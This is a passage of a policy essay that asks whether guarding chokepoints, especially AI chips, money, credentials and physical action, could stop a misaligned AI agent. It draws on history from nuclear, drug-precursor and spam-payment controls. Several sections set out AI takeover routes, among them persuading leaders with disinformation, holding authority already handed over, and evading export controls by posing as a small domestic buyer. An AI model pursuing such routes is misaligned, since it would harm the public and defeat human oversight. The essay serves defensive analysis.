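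Luuk then added chokepoints, which in the model are steps that take longer because they need authorisation. In the software version, the lead of the agent with β = 0.9 over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Luuk infers that chokepoints slow highly intelligent agents disproportionately, but the drop is largely what happens to any ratio when the same delay is added to both sides. If two agents need 10 days and 90 days, and approvals add 40 days for each, the ratio falls from 9 to 2.6, but the faster agent still finishes first. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to refuse the request. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration of the formula's consequences and does not claim that it models real AI systems.

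### A list drawn up by the weaker side

People wrote the list of resources, and the adversary may understand the world much better than they do. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory made a similar complaint about RAND's study. It accused the team of trying to predict the thinking of something vastly smarter than themselves, and of giving no reason why an AI would keep to three kinds of attack.

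A list of resources is less likely than a list of attacks to omit something nobody has foreseen, because it covers what any attack needs. The risk of omission still depends on how specifically the list describes those resources. A government in 1900 that wanted to prevent the sudden destruction of a city would have watched armies, artillery and explosives. In 1945 a single bomb containing about 64 kilograms of uranium destroyed most of Hiroshima. Destroying a city still took a large release of energy, but uranium could now supply it, and nobody in 1900 could have added uranium to the list by thinking harder about artillery.

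The atomic bomb was a new kind of weapon, but it turned out to have a chokepoint of its own in enriched uranium. This gives some reason to hope that a route that avoids today's scarce resources would depend on another one. But defenders would have to identify that resource and find someone to guard it before the agent had enough of it.

### Persuasion alone

An agent that can only send messages might persuade people to do everything else, using their own money, passwords and physical labor. No guard would see a request from the agent. Unless somebody checks what those people do, the route's set of chokepoints is empty, so no choice of guards can block it.

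RAND's report, for example, considers a route to nuclear war in which an agent misleads leaders about an adversary until they believe a strike is necessary. According to The Sociable, the report calls this "soft" disinformation, as opposed to the "hard" kind, which involves manipulated data or technical signals. An agent would usually need access to the systems that carry signals in order to manipulate them, so guarding credentials could block the attempt. To spread soft disinformation, it may need only someone in power who will read or hear the message.

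The Observatory adds that an agent can take control of a population without killing most of it. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million. The country then surrendered. An AI in control could later cause extinction by any means it liked. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objected that this moves the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately studied ways of killing everyone. The reply was that control makes killing easier and that an AI with control would be in no hurry.

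Rotterdam is a poor example of control without resources. The bombing frightened the Dutch because Germany had an air force that could do the same to other cities and an army already in the country. The example does show that control can require few deaths, so RAND's figures are of limited use for judging catastrophes short of extinction.

Luuk accepts that an agent may manipulate people and asks whether it can quickly gain authority over something critical that way. Institutions can make this difficult by dividing duties, checking identities independently and requiring approval through a separate channel, so that deceiving one employee is not enough. This is a good answer for a bank or a power station, but a weaker one for an electorate or a head of government who can legally act alone, because the rules may not require anyone else's approval. Many persuasion scenarios fall between these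 cases. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario, for instance, an agent orders proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them, so the companies that fill the order could refuse it.

### Authority that nobody had to seize

An agent that starts with enough authority does not need to persuade anyone. *Takeover Not Required*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's series of single-author essays, argues that people will willingly hand over control of the economy and infrastructure. Essays in the series do not speak for the institute as a whole.

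The argument begins with financial incentives. In 2016 Google used an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%, and companies now let AI models write and run code, often with little human oversight. The essay then describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading systems. One has a team that checks every recommendation, and the other follows the system's advice without checking it. If the system reliably beats human traders, the second firm can make many more trades and earn more. Cautious firms then lose ground, which increases the pressure to stop checking.

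According to the essay, the first system capable of threatening humanity will probably already be running much of the economy. People connect everything to the system that performs best on the widest range of tasks, and no clear line separates that system from the slightly weaker one before it. The system also becomes harder to remove. If a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200, switching the AI off would mean 100 more deaths a week, even though the hospital would only be returning to its earlier performance.

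The essay's last step concerns shutting everything down in an emergency. It gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the tribute became a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The essay concludes that we should not expect a much longer shutdown when the threat is disputed and rival governments are involved.

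The part about incentives is more convincing than the part about shutdown. A tribute to Edison offered the public no protection, so people had little reason to bear the cost. In the spring of 2020, many governments closed schools, borders and businesses within weeks to slow a disease, at far greater expense. But people were already dying by then, and an AI system that behaved well until it was ready to act would give less warning. The example of the trading firms also holds only if checking adds nothing. A firm that checks may earn more where the system still makes expensive mistakes.

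An agent that already runs an electricity grid still needs physical action to do harm with it, so the necessity premise is literally true, but the agent makes no request that a guard could refuse. Luuk calls one version of this a "disaster waiting to happen", in which machinery capable of catastrophe already exists and only a narrow permission restricts its use. In Luuk's formula, the term C can produce such a disaster on its own, so the agent may not need to be very intelligent. A society might also lose control gradually, without any one agent misusing anything. Boudreaux, another researcher whom The Debrief quotes, thinks an existential loss could consist of people no longer engaging in meaningful activity. A loss like that would not begin with a request to a guard.

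### Wider categories, weaker guards

Supporters of the premise could answer all these cases by widening the four categories. Persuading a general would count as physical action, because the general's orders move missiles. A voter's trust would count as a credential, and a promise as a kind of money. With definitions this broad, it is hard to describe a route that needs none of the four, but the categories also become hard to guard.

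| Resource | Version that someone can guard | Version that every route could plausibly need |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large numbers of advanced chips | Any working computer |
| Money | Payments through banks and regulated exchanges | Anything a person would accept in return for help |
| Credentials | Access keys and verified accounts | Any reason for someone to trust the agent |
| Physical action | Particular plants, laboratories and weapons | Anything that a machine or a person does |

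The argument for guarding chokepoints works only if a single definition of each resource makes all the premises true. Let N be the narrow versions in the middle column and W the wide versions on the right. The case for necessity shows at most that every route needs something in W, while guards can control only N. Everything in N also belongs to W, but a route can use something in W without using anything in N, as when an agent talks to a president. The argument therefore changes the meaning of its terms if it uses W to show necessity and N to show that supply is narrow.

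A weaker claim holds for routes that need a lot of something, such as hundreds of millions of copies, large quantities of a chemical, or machines that can reach people all over the planet. With present technology, these routes require things in the middle column, and an agent would probably need time and experiments to change that. The claim applies to RAND's requirement of control over physical systems and to most stages of the story about human-level copies. A guard set made of N covers these routes even when nobody has thought of them in detail.

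That leaves agents that persuade someone in authority and agents that already have authority. Guarding against them requires checking how people and machines use their authority, as well as who receives it. Luuk recommends approval by more than one person and physical keys for the most dangerous actions, which he calls "physics in the loop". An agent in charge of a grid would then have to request permission for certain actions, and someone could refuse. Luuk concedes that these measures cannot stop an agent that gets past the controls and acts before anyone responds, which is most likely where everything happens in software, as with automated financial transfers. He also expects commercial pressure against them, because companies want their agents to have broad powers and every approval takes time.

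## How chokepoints have held against human adversaries

Defenders have guarded chokepoints against people for decades. Governments have watched weapons-grade uranium and plutonium since the 1940s and the chemicals used to make methamphetamine since the late 1980s. Since about 2011, card companies have shut down the merchant accounts of sellers who advertise through spam email. None of these defenders had to predict individual plots. Their results have varied. There has been no known terrorist nuclear weapon in decades, but a drug market was almost back to normal within 18 months.

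### Uranium and plutonium

A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that split other nuclei, and the number of splits has to multiply before the material blows itself apart. Plutonium can sustain such a reaction, and so can uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium can't, because less than 1% of it is uranium-235. Anyone who wants a bomb must therefore enrich uranium in a specialised plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it in a chemical plant. A few rarer materials would work, but they come from reactors too. Hydrogen bombs also need these materials, since every known design uses a smaller fission bomb to set off the main explosion.

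At least ten states have nonetheless obtained the material. Nine have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built six before dismantling them. Some had help from trade meant for peaceful purposes. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Pakistan's enrichment programme relied on designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a firm in the enrichment business. North Korea joined the treaty that bans new nuclear states, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

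Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, fewer than people once expected. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Controls on nuclear material deserve some of the credit, but Germany and Japan have the industry to make a bomb and have chosen not to, partly because an ally with nuclear weapons protects them. The controls mostly just delay a government that is determined to have a bomb, because a state with land, engineers and a budget can produce its own material.

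Smaller groups can't build an enrichment plant unnoticed, so they would have to steal the material or buy it from a thief. Since 1995, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has recorded trafficking and other events in which nuclear or radioactive material escapes official control in its *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the database includes 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and the material is still missing in more than 59% of those cases, or roughly 240 thefts.

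These totals overstate the danger because most of the material could not make a bomb. The database includes medical and industrial sources and contaminated scrap metal. *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (Feder, 2026) reports that only about 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, and that category includes uranium not enriched enough for a weapon. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives an older but more telling count. Of the 3,686 incidents recorded by then, 290 involved trafficking or malicious intent, and among those, 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium.

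The database can't show how many thefts the guards missed. Governments report to it voluntarily, as the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) notes, and 145 states take part. Late reports also distort the yearly figures. The count rose from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025, but Environment Africa Magazine (2026) attributes the increase to states reporting older cases. Few seizures could mean that little material is on the market or that the police find little of it.

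The better evidence is that no group outside a government has built a nuclear weapon, as far as anyone knows, though at least two have wanted one. Al-Qaeda looked for nuclear material, and so did Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that recruited scientists and explored uranium mining in Australia. Aum gave up on the bomb and made nerve gas, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The chokepoint on nuclear material did not stop Aum from attacking, but it left the cult with a far less destructive weapon.

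It is hard to say how much of this record is due to the guards. A group with stolen uranium would still need people who could turn it into a weapon, along with time, money and a place to work unobserved. Few groups have tried, and most terrorists have found guns and ordinary explosives good enough. The absence of a terrorist nuclear bomb could mean that guarding the material works, or that building a bomb is too difficult for small groups.

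### The chemicals for methamphetamine

Methamphetamine producers need precursors, chemicals that become part of the finished drug. The usual ones, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, are also ordinary medicines. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, point out that both are cheap and easy to find because the pharmaceutical industry uses them so widely. Controls on these chemicals therefore have to let most of the trade through.

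The best-known test came in mid-1995, when the US government shut down wholesale suppliers whose precursor chemicals were reaching illegal methamphetamine producers. A few distributors handled much of this supply, so the loss was large and sudden. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, drug treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests also halved, but the study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

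Prices returned to their earlier level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests took about 18 months to return to nearly their earlier levels. Producers had evidently found other sources.

The figures come from California. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a review of the research, lists the comparisons that support them. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change over the same period, so a general decline in drug use or in hospital record-keeping is an unlikely explanation. The shutdown's effect is harder to separate from that of a federal law that tightened rules on the same chemicals in the same year. Researchers who studied the law credit it with a 48% fall in California's hospital admissions and a drop of about 68 percentage points in purity. Dobkin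 and Nicosia attribute almost the same effects to the shutdown, so the two groups may have measured the same declines and attributed them to different causes.

Giommoni and colleagues screened more than 11,000 search results and kept 26 studies, which cover 37 interventions against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. When a rule worked, the effect lasted from a few months to seven years. Rules commonly failed because they covered a chemical that producers weren't using, because they affected only small producers, or because suppliers found another source or route. About a quarter of the studies had a high risk of confusing the effect of a rule with that of another change at the time.

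Their counts also suggest that guarding wholesalers works better than guarding shops. Five of the ten interventions aimed at wholesale trade worked, compared with seven of the 25 aimed at shops. Police twice closed a company that was diverting chemicals, and both closures worked, at least for a while. The numbers are small and some interventions overlapped, but the pattern is what we would expect if supply is easier to restrict where it is narrow. A wholesaler may supply many laboratories, while a customer refused by one shop can go to another.

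From 2004, American states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, and a federal law followed in 2006. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used the states' different adoption dates to estimate the effect. The rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%, but consumption of the drug did not measurably change.

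Imports explain much of this result. In another study in the review, Freylejer and Orr estimate that the rules raised the cost of producing methamphetamine inside the United States by 114% to 190%. Buyers then switched to the Mexican product. Near the south-western border, the share of methamphetamine that came from abroad rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85%. Prices still rose, by 30% to 35% near the border and 40% to 55% in the places farthest from it, but the switch to imports removed 62% to 83% of the effect the rules would otherwise have had on price. Dobkin and colleagues, by contrast, found no effect on price, but neither study suggests that the rules caused a lasting shortage.

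Mexico then tightened its own controls and banned the chemicals in 2008. The closure of a Mexican company in 2007 at first cut treatment admissions by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. Producers in Mexico responded by switching to a process that starts from different chemicals. By 2017, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2019), methamphetamine on American streets averaged more than 90% purity, and prices were low. That is about as pure as it was before the 1995 shutdown. Jones (2025), a US public health official, told the US Sentencing Commission that availability, purity and potency had all risen over the past 10 to 15 years.

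Controls on chemicals used to make cocaine worked for longer, but only after a second attempt. The United States began regulating one of these chemicals in 1989, and cocaine prices rose by 36% for a year or two. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of a close substitute surged. When the government regulated the substitute in 2006, 17 years after its first rule, the price of cocaine doubled, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Researchers who followed the market for five to eight years saw little or no recovery, although world cocaine production has since reached record levels.

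### Payment for goods advertised by spam

Sellers of counterfeit pills, watches and software once relied heavily on spam email to find customers. Each sale required a web address, a server, a product, delivery and a way to take payment. Filters and takedowns aimed at the email and websites had not stopped the sellers. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined how many suppliers met each need, and how hard they would be to replace, in *Click Trajectories* (2011).

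Researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, some from anti-spam companies and some from infected computers they were monitoring. Software visited the links and grouped the websites by the business behind them. Most of the sites belonged to "affiliate programs", in which a central business runs the shop and pays independent advertisers a commission on each sale. The researchers then placed more than 100 orders and learned which bank received the money for 76 of them.

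| Need | Concentration in 2010 | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | One registrar handled almost 40% of the domains | Often less than $1 each in bulk |
| Server | One provider hosted more than 10% of the websites | Low, with thousands of providers available |
| Bank account | Three banks handled more than 95% of the goods | Days or weeks, plus fees and money held in reserve |

The 76 purchases were processed by only 13 banks. Thousands of banks can accept card payments, but few will knowingly deal with businesses that card companies consider high-risk, and opening an account requires vetting and paperwork. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months. Many sellers had changed banks by then, but only one of the banks they moved to was not one of the original 13.

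Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and by late that year brand owners had begun to complain about individual sellers. A brand owner would buy a fake product, the card network would trace the account that took the payment, and the bank would have to act or face a fine. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) could observe this enforcement from late 2011. In *Priceless*, they tracked 40 affiliate programs over about two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 went through, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints.

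Nearly every account that drew a complaint disappeared from the researchers' purchases within 30 days. The researchers then looked at what happened to the next order from the same seller, and compared this with what happened when accounts went out of use without a complaint.

| Next order after an account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | about 10% |
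| Went through at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Did not go through | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks, which is expensive. Banks hold back about 10% of a risky merchant's takings for three to six months, and a seller who is forced out may lose all of that money, sometimes more than $1 million. But complaints did not consistently stop sellers from taking payments. Among drug sellers, 13% could no longer take payments after a complaint, compared with 18% without one. Among software sellers, the shares were 38% and 18%, although the 38% is only six accounts out of 16.

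Other evidence supports the difference between the software and drug trades. One software manufacturer had pursued every program that sold its products and every new account those programs opened, so a bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint soon afterwards. Within weeks, a member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote that all the software programs had closed. The drug market was larger and more profitable, complaints against its sellers were less thorough, and most of them survived.

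The survivors adapted in ways that cost them sales. Some asked new customers for identity documents, to keep out investigators posing as buyers. One advertiser said only about 10% of orders were now going through. Others swapped brand-name drugs for generic versions so that the brand owner had no grounds to complain. Many misdescribed their business to the card network. In 2010 close to 90% of drug purchases carried the right category code, but over the last eight months of the study almost half carried a wrong one.

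The paper lists several limits. The study covers only Visa, the purchases were uneven over time, and some orders may have been refused because the seller had spotted the researchers, not because it had lost its bank. The accounts that drew complaints were also not chosen at random. Still, a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could identify an account whose loss would cost the seller far more.

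### Cryptocurrency

A few of the sellers who lost their card payments tried Bitcoin, but McCoy and colleagues report that it did not work. This was probably because someone buying cheap software online in 2012 was unlikely to own any Bitcoin and would not go to the trouble of getting some for one purchase. The banks were a chokepoint for spam because buyers wanted to pay by card, even though other ways to pay existed.

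Cryptocurrency works better for criminals when their payers are more motivated. Silk Road, an online drug market that opened in 2011, took only Bitcoin, and its customers put up with the inconvenience. From about 2013, ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files with malicious software and demand payment for the key, also took Bitcoin. A hospital that can't read its patient records has a strong reason to learn quickly how to buy it. The gangs don't need a bank to accept them as customers, so the method that ruined the software sellers doesn't work against them.

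Some checks on ransom payments remain. Bitcoin transfers appear on a public ledger, and a criminal who wants ordinary money usually has to use an exchange, which may be required by law to identify its customers. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast, paid about 75 bitcoin to a ransomware gang. A month later the US Justice Department seized about 64 of them, but the company had already shut its pipeline for several days. Ransomware gangs once had to get past a few banks that could refuse a payment in advance, but now they face many exchanges in many countries that may catch some of the money later. Anyone who can buy what they need directly with cryptocurrency, as an AI agent might, can avoid the exchanges too.

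### How the three cases compare

| | Uranium and plutonium | Methamphetamine chemicals | Card payments for spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | None for a nuclear bomb | Other chemicals and other countries | Other banks, and later cryptocurrency for some crimes |
| Suppliers | Few plants, mostly under government control | Few wholesalers but very many shops | Three banks for more than 95% of the goods |
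| Lawful trade | Small for weapons-grade material | Large, because the chemicals are common medicines | Enormous, but small for high-risk merchants |
| Speed of adaptation | Years or decades for states, with no known success by other groups | Four months for price, about 18 months for the rest | Days or weeks for a new account |

Whether a guard lasted depended more on the available substitutes than on the number of suppliers. Nothing replaces the fissile material in a bomb, but methamphetamine producers could change their chemicals and spam sellers could change banks. The spam sellers had the most concentrated supply of the three, yet most of those selling drugs were taking payments again soon after a complaint. For both the producers and the spam sellers, a narrow supply made the first disruption severe, as in 1995, but didn't make it last.

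Guards can spot a dangerous request more easily when there is little lawful trade in the same thing. About 20 million shipments of radioactive material travel each year, according to an IAEA estimate cited by the American Nuclear Society, but hardly any of them could supply a bomb. An unexplained request for weapons-grade plutonium is therefore alarming in itself. Cold medicine is an ordinary purchase, so the shop rules mostly limited quantities and recorded names. A fake pharmacy's card transactions also look like anyone else's, so payment guards bought the product to find out what the account was for.

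Guards also have to respond faster than the adversary adapts. The card networks could usually close an account in less than a month, and a seller needed days or weeks to open another, so a brand owner who kept complaining could stay ahead. Drug regulators took years to write each new rule, while producers needed months to get around the last one.

### What carries over to AI systems

Two practical lessons should apply to any adversary, human or not, because they depend on the supply and on how quickly the guard acts. Guarding the wholesaler is better than guarding the shop. A guard also has to follow the adversary to the next supplier, as the software manufacturer did, because a refusal without follow-up mostly moves the problem.

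Preventing a catastrophe requires a stricter standard of success than drug and payment controls do. Those controls aim to reduce a flow, and a rule that halves hospital admissions for a year does a lot of good. Preventing a catastrophe means that no route can succeed, so 18 months of protection would help only if defenders used the time to put something permanent in place. Regulators also learned which chemicals mattered by watching producers get around the rules. If the harm is irreversible, defenders may have no chance to learn from the first failure. Of the three cases, only nuclear controls have come near the required standard, and only against small groups, not states.

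Human adversaries also had weaknesses that an AI agent may lack. They were few, they slept, and they could go to prison. Most of the drug producers and spammers wanted a profit, so a guard could stop them by making the business unprofitable without making it impossible. An agent with some other goal might continue at a loss. It might also run many copies of itself and try a hundred suppliers in the time a person needs to try one.

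Greater speed would shorten only part of the delay, though. When a spam seller lost its account, it had to find a new bank and wait for that bank's checks. An agent could speed up the search, but the bank decides how long its checks take. A supplier that doesn't rush its checks therefore keeps some protection against a faster adversary, provided that the agent can't apply everywhere at once or get help from someone who already has an account.

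The states that built nuclear weapons are a closer match for a very capable adversary, because they had money, scientists and patience. Guards did not stop them. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and took about three years. But these states also had territory, where they could build plants and turn inspectors away. An AI agent working alone would in effect have the scientists but not the territory, so it would fall somewhere between a state and a terrorist group. If a government or a large company gave it a protected site, it would be closer to a state.

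The record against terrorist groups is the most encouraging but also the hardest to apply to AI. Small groups may have failed to build a nuclear bomb because they couldn't get the material, in which case guarding it should also work against an AI agent. But they may have failed because they had too few skilled people, and an AI could supply the missing skill. We can't tell from the history which explanation is right, because no group is known to have had both the material and a serious team. The same doubt applies to the comparison of AI chips with uranium, which also holds only if chips have no good substitute.

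## Computing power as a chokepoint

Compute is the strongest candidate for a chokepoint among the four resources, because an AI system needs it to run at all. An agent without money can look for people who will help for free, but it can't do anything without a processor. It also needs compute for as long as it operates, whereas a thief who has stolen enriched uranium no longer depends on the plant that made it. If the agent runs on a rented server, the cloud company can switch the server off once it learns the agent is there. Chips do have partial substitutes, since older, slower or rented chips can do the same calculations, and better software can reduce the number needed.

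### Where the chips come from

Advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's best chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory that the chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest patterns onto silicon, and each machine costs well over $100 million. Barnett and colleagues count only dozens of highly advanced chip factories in the world. These are so large, costly and fragile that rival governments could check from outside whether one had shut down, using satellite images and electricity use.

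The US government has used this chokepoint against China since October 2022. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. It has since stopped selling the H200, the best chip it had permission to ship there. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, even though China can't buy its most advanced machines.

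More people and companies have access to chips further down the supply chain. ASML has no competitor for its best chipmaking machines, but hundreds of companies own finished chips, and anyone with an account can rent time on them. Barnett and colleagues also cite forecasts from 2025 that the world's AI compute would increase tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Controls at the factory can withhold new chips but can't recover those already sold.

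### The comparison with uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues give two main reasons for treating chips like enriched uranium. Chips and enriched uranium are both very expensive to produce and require intricate manufacturing. And the amount of compute largely determines how capable a model is, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its score on standard benchmarks, and steady improvement as compute grew by a factor of 10¹⁵. This is good evidence that more compute helps, but if the correlation covers a similarly wide range, two models with the same score could still differ more than tenfold in the compute they used.

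Under their proposal, sellers of high-end chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit buyers, tamper-evident cameras would show that declared chips were still in place, and officials would verify that obsolete chips were scrapped, not quietly resold. Firmware, the code closest to the hardware, would add further controls. A chip might need a regularly renewed cryptographic permit to keep working, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the firmware to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but not to provide perfect security.

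For a guard, chips differ from uranium in several ways:

- Physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but the number of chips a given model needs falls as software improves.
- Nobody can use uranium over the internet, but a company in one country can use chips in another.
- A bomb uses up its uranium. Training produces a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it.
- Hardly anyone has a lawful use for weapons-grade uranium, but lawful customers buy millions of AI chips a year.

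Two other differences from uranium make chips easier to guard. Chips go out of date within a few years, so an adversary who is cut off from new ones falls behind. They can also have locks built into them.

### Training a model, running it and running many copies

Discussions of compute often fail to distinguish between the compute needed to train a frontier model, to run one copy of it, and to run enough copies to matter. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the model means loading the finished weights and using them to calculate each answer.

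Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 on more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and in 2025 xAI used a cluster of 200,000 chips in training Grok 4. Data centers of that size are hard to hide, and few companies can fill one with chips.

The number of chips needed for one copy of a model depends mainly on memory. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 of them can hold the weights, and 16 chips, or two standard servers, leave some room for working memory. A run on 10,000 chips uses 625 times as many, so a guard who looks only for requests that large would miss a customer who wants enough chips for one copy.

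The number of copies that matters depends on the plan. For scale, a US export rule from November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the same figure and describes it as a very small cluster.

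| Need | Rough number of H100s |
|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Tens of thousands or more, for weeks or months |
| Run one copy of a trillion-weight model | 16 |
| Run 47 copies | 760, the US threshold |

A cluster of 760 chips is small for a company that wants to train a leading model, but it would run 47 copies of a model, each of which can work on many tasks at once. If each copy handled 50 tasks, the cluster would do the work of 2,350 agents. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions of copies in the Cold Takes scenario, but more than the number of people in most criminal groups.

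### Measures for a halt

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Their proposal distinguishes between restrictions on training, on inference (running a trained model) and on post-training (further changes to a model after its main training). They note that measures aimed at training lose much of their relevance if someone has already trained a dangerous system.

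Each measure's grade reflects how ready its technology was in 2025. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means significant effort is needed, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Readiness | Some of the measures |
|---|---|
| High | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres, shutting down factories, setting compute limits for training, limiting the release of open models |
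| Medium | Gathering AI chips into a few declared data centres, restricting factory equipment, protecting weights from theft, building chips that can run models but not train them efficiently |
| Low | Chips that report their own location, monitoring by software, monitoring consumer computers, models that run only on particular hardware |

Many of the measures that are ready involve large, visible targets such as factories, shipments and data centres. The measures that would help most against a single copy of an AI on ordinary hardware, such as monitoring consumer computers, are mostly not ready. Barnett and colleagues hope that consumer computers could stay exempt, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work comes to need very little compute.

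One of their plans, a moratorium on making new AI chips, avoids much of this difficulty because governments would only have to confirm that the factories had stopped. Barnett and colleagues think it could delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips. They add that it would work better the sooner it started, because each year of production adds chips that the moratorium would not cover.

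### Smuggled and rented chips

The largest recent smuggling claim concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed helped move nearly $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. Nobody has confirmed the allegation. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, that sum would buy 300,000 to 400,000 chips, enough for several frontier training runs.

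Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, studied the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group and concluded that the companies had developed them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China. Singh notes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DePue published the finding as a post on X, so it has not had the scrutiny of a formal paper. If DePue is right, the companies either smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

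Renting was easier, and estimates of its extent vary. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in April 2026 that chips rented abroad made up more than a third of China's AI compute, but revised this to about a fifth in November, using a new model. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that Singh cites, expected the share to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Rented chips matter more for frontier work because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they are a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100s.

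The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. Its November 2026 rule changed this. The stated aim is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give companies based in China, or owned from there, more than the 12 million units. Data centres already above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American buyers.

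The rule may not last in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought the existing law was not enough. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and points out that it doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

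Black-market prices suggest that the controls have some effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the price of a rack of B300 chips, part of the Blackwell generation, had risen to $2.8 million, and that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. The high price means that the chips are hard to get, but someone is still selling them.

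The main weakness of these controls against an AI agent is that they sort customers by nationality. An agent posing as a small American company would avoid the restrictions on Chinese customers, and its request for 16 chips would be far below the threshold. A January 2026 rule has the same limitation. It moved H200-class chips for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, applicants must list remote users from seven named countries, including China, Russia and North Korea.

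The new rule could still help indirectly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are from restricted countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A cloud company that has to establish who owns each large customer would be better placed to notice one that no person or company owns.

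### Knowing where a chip is

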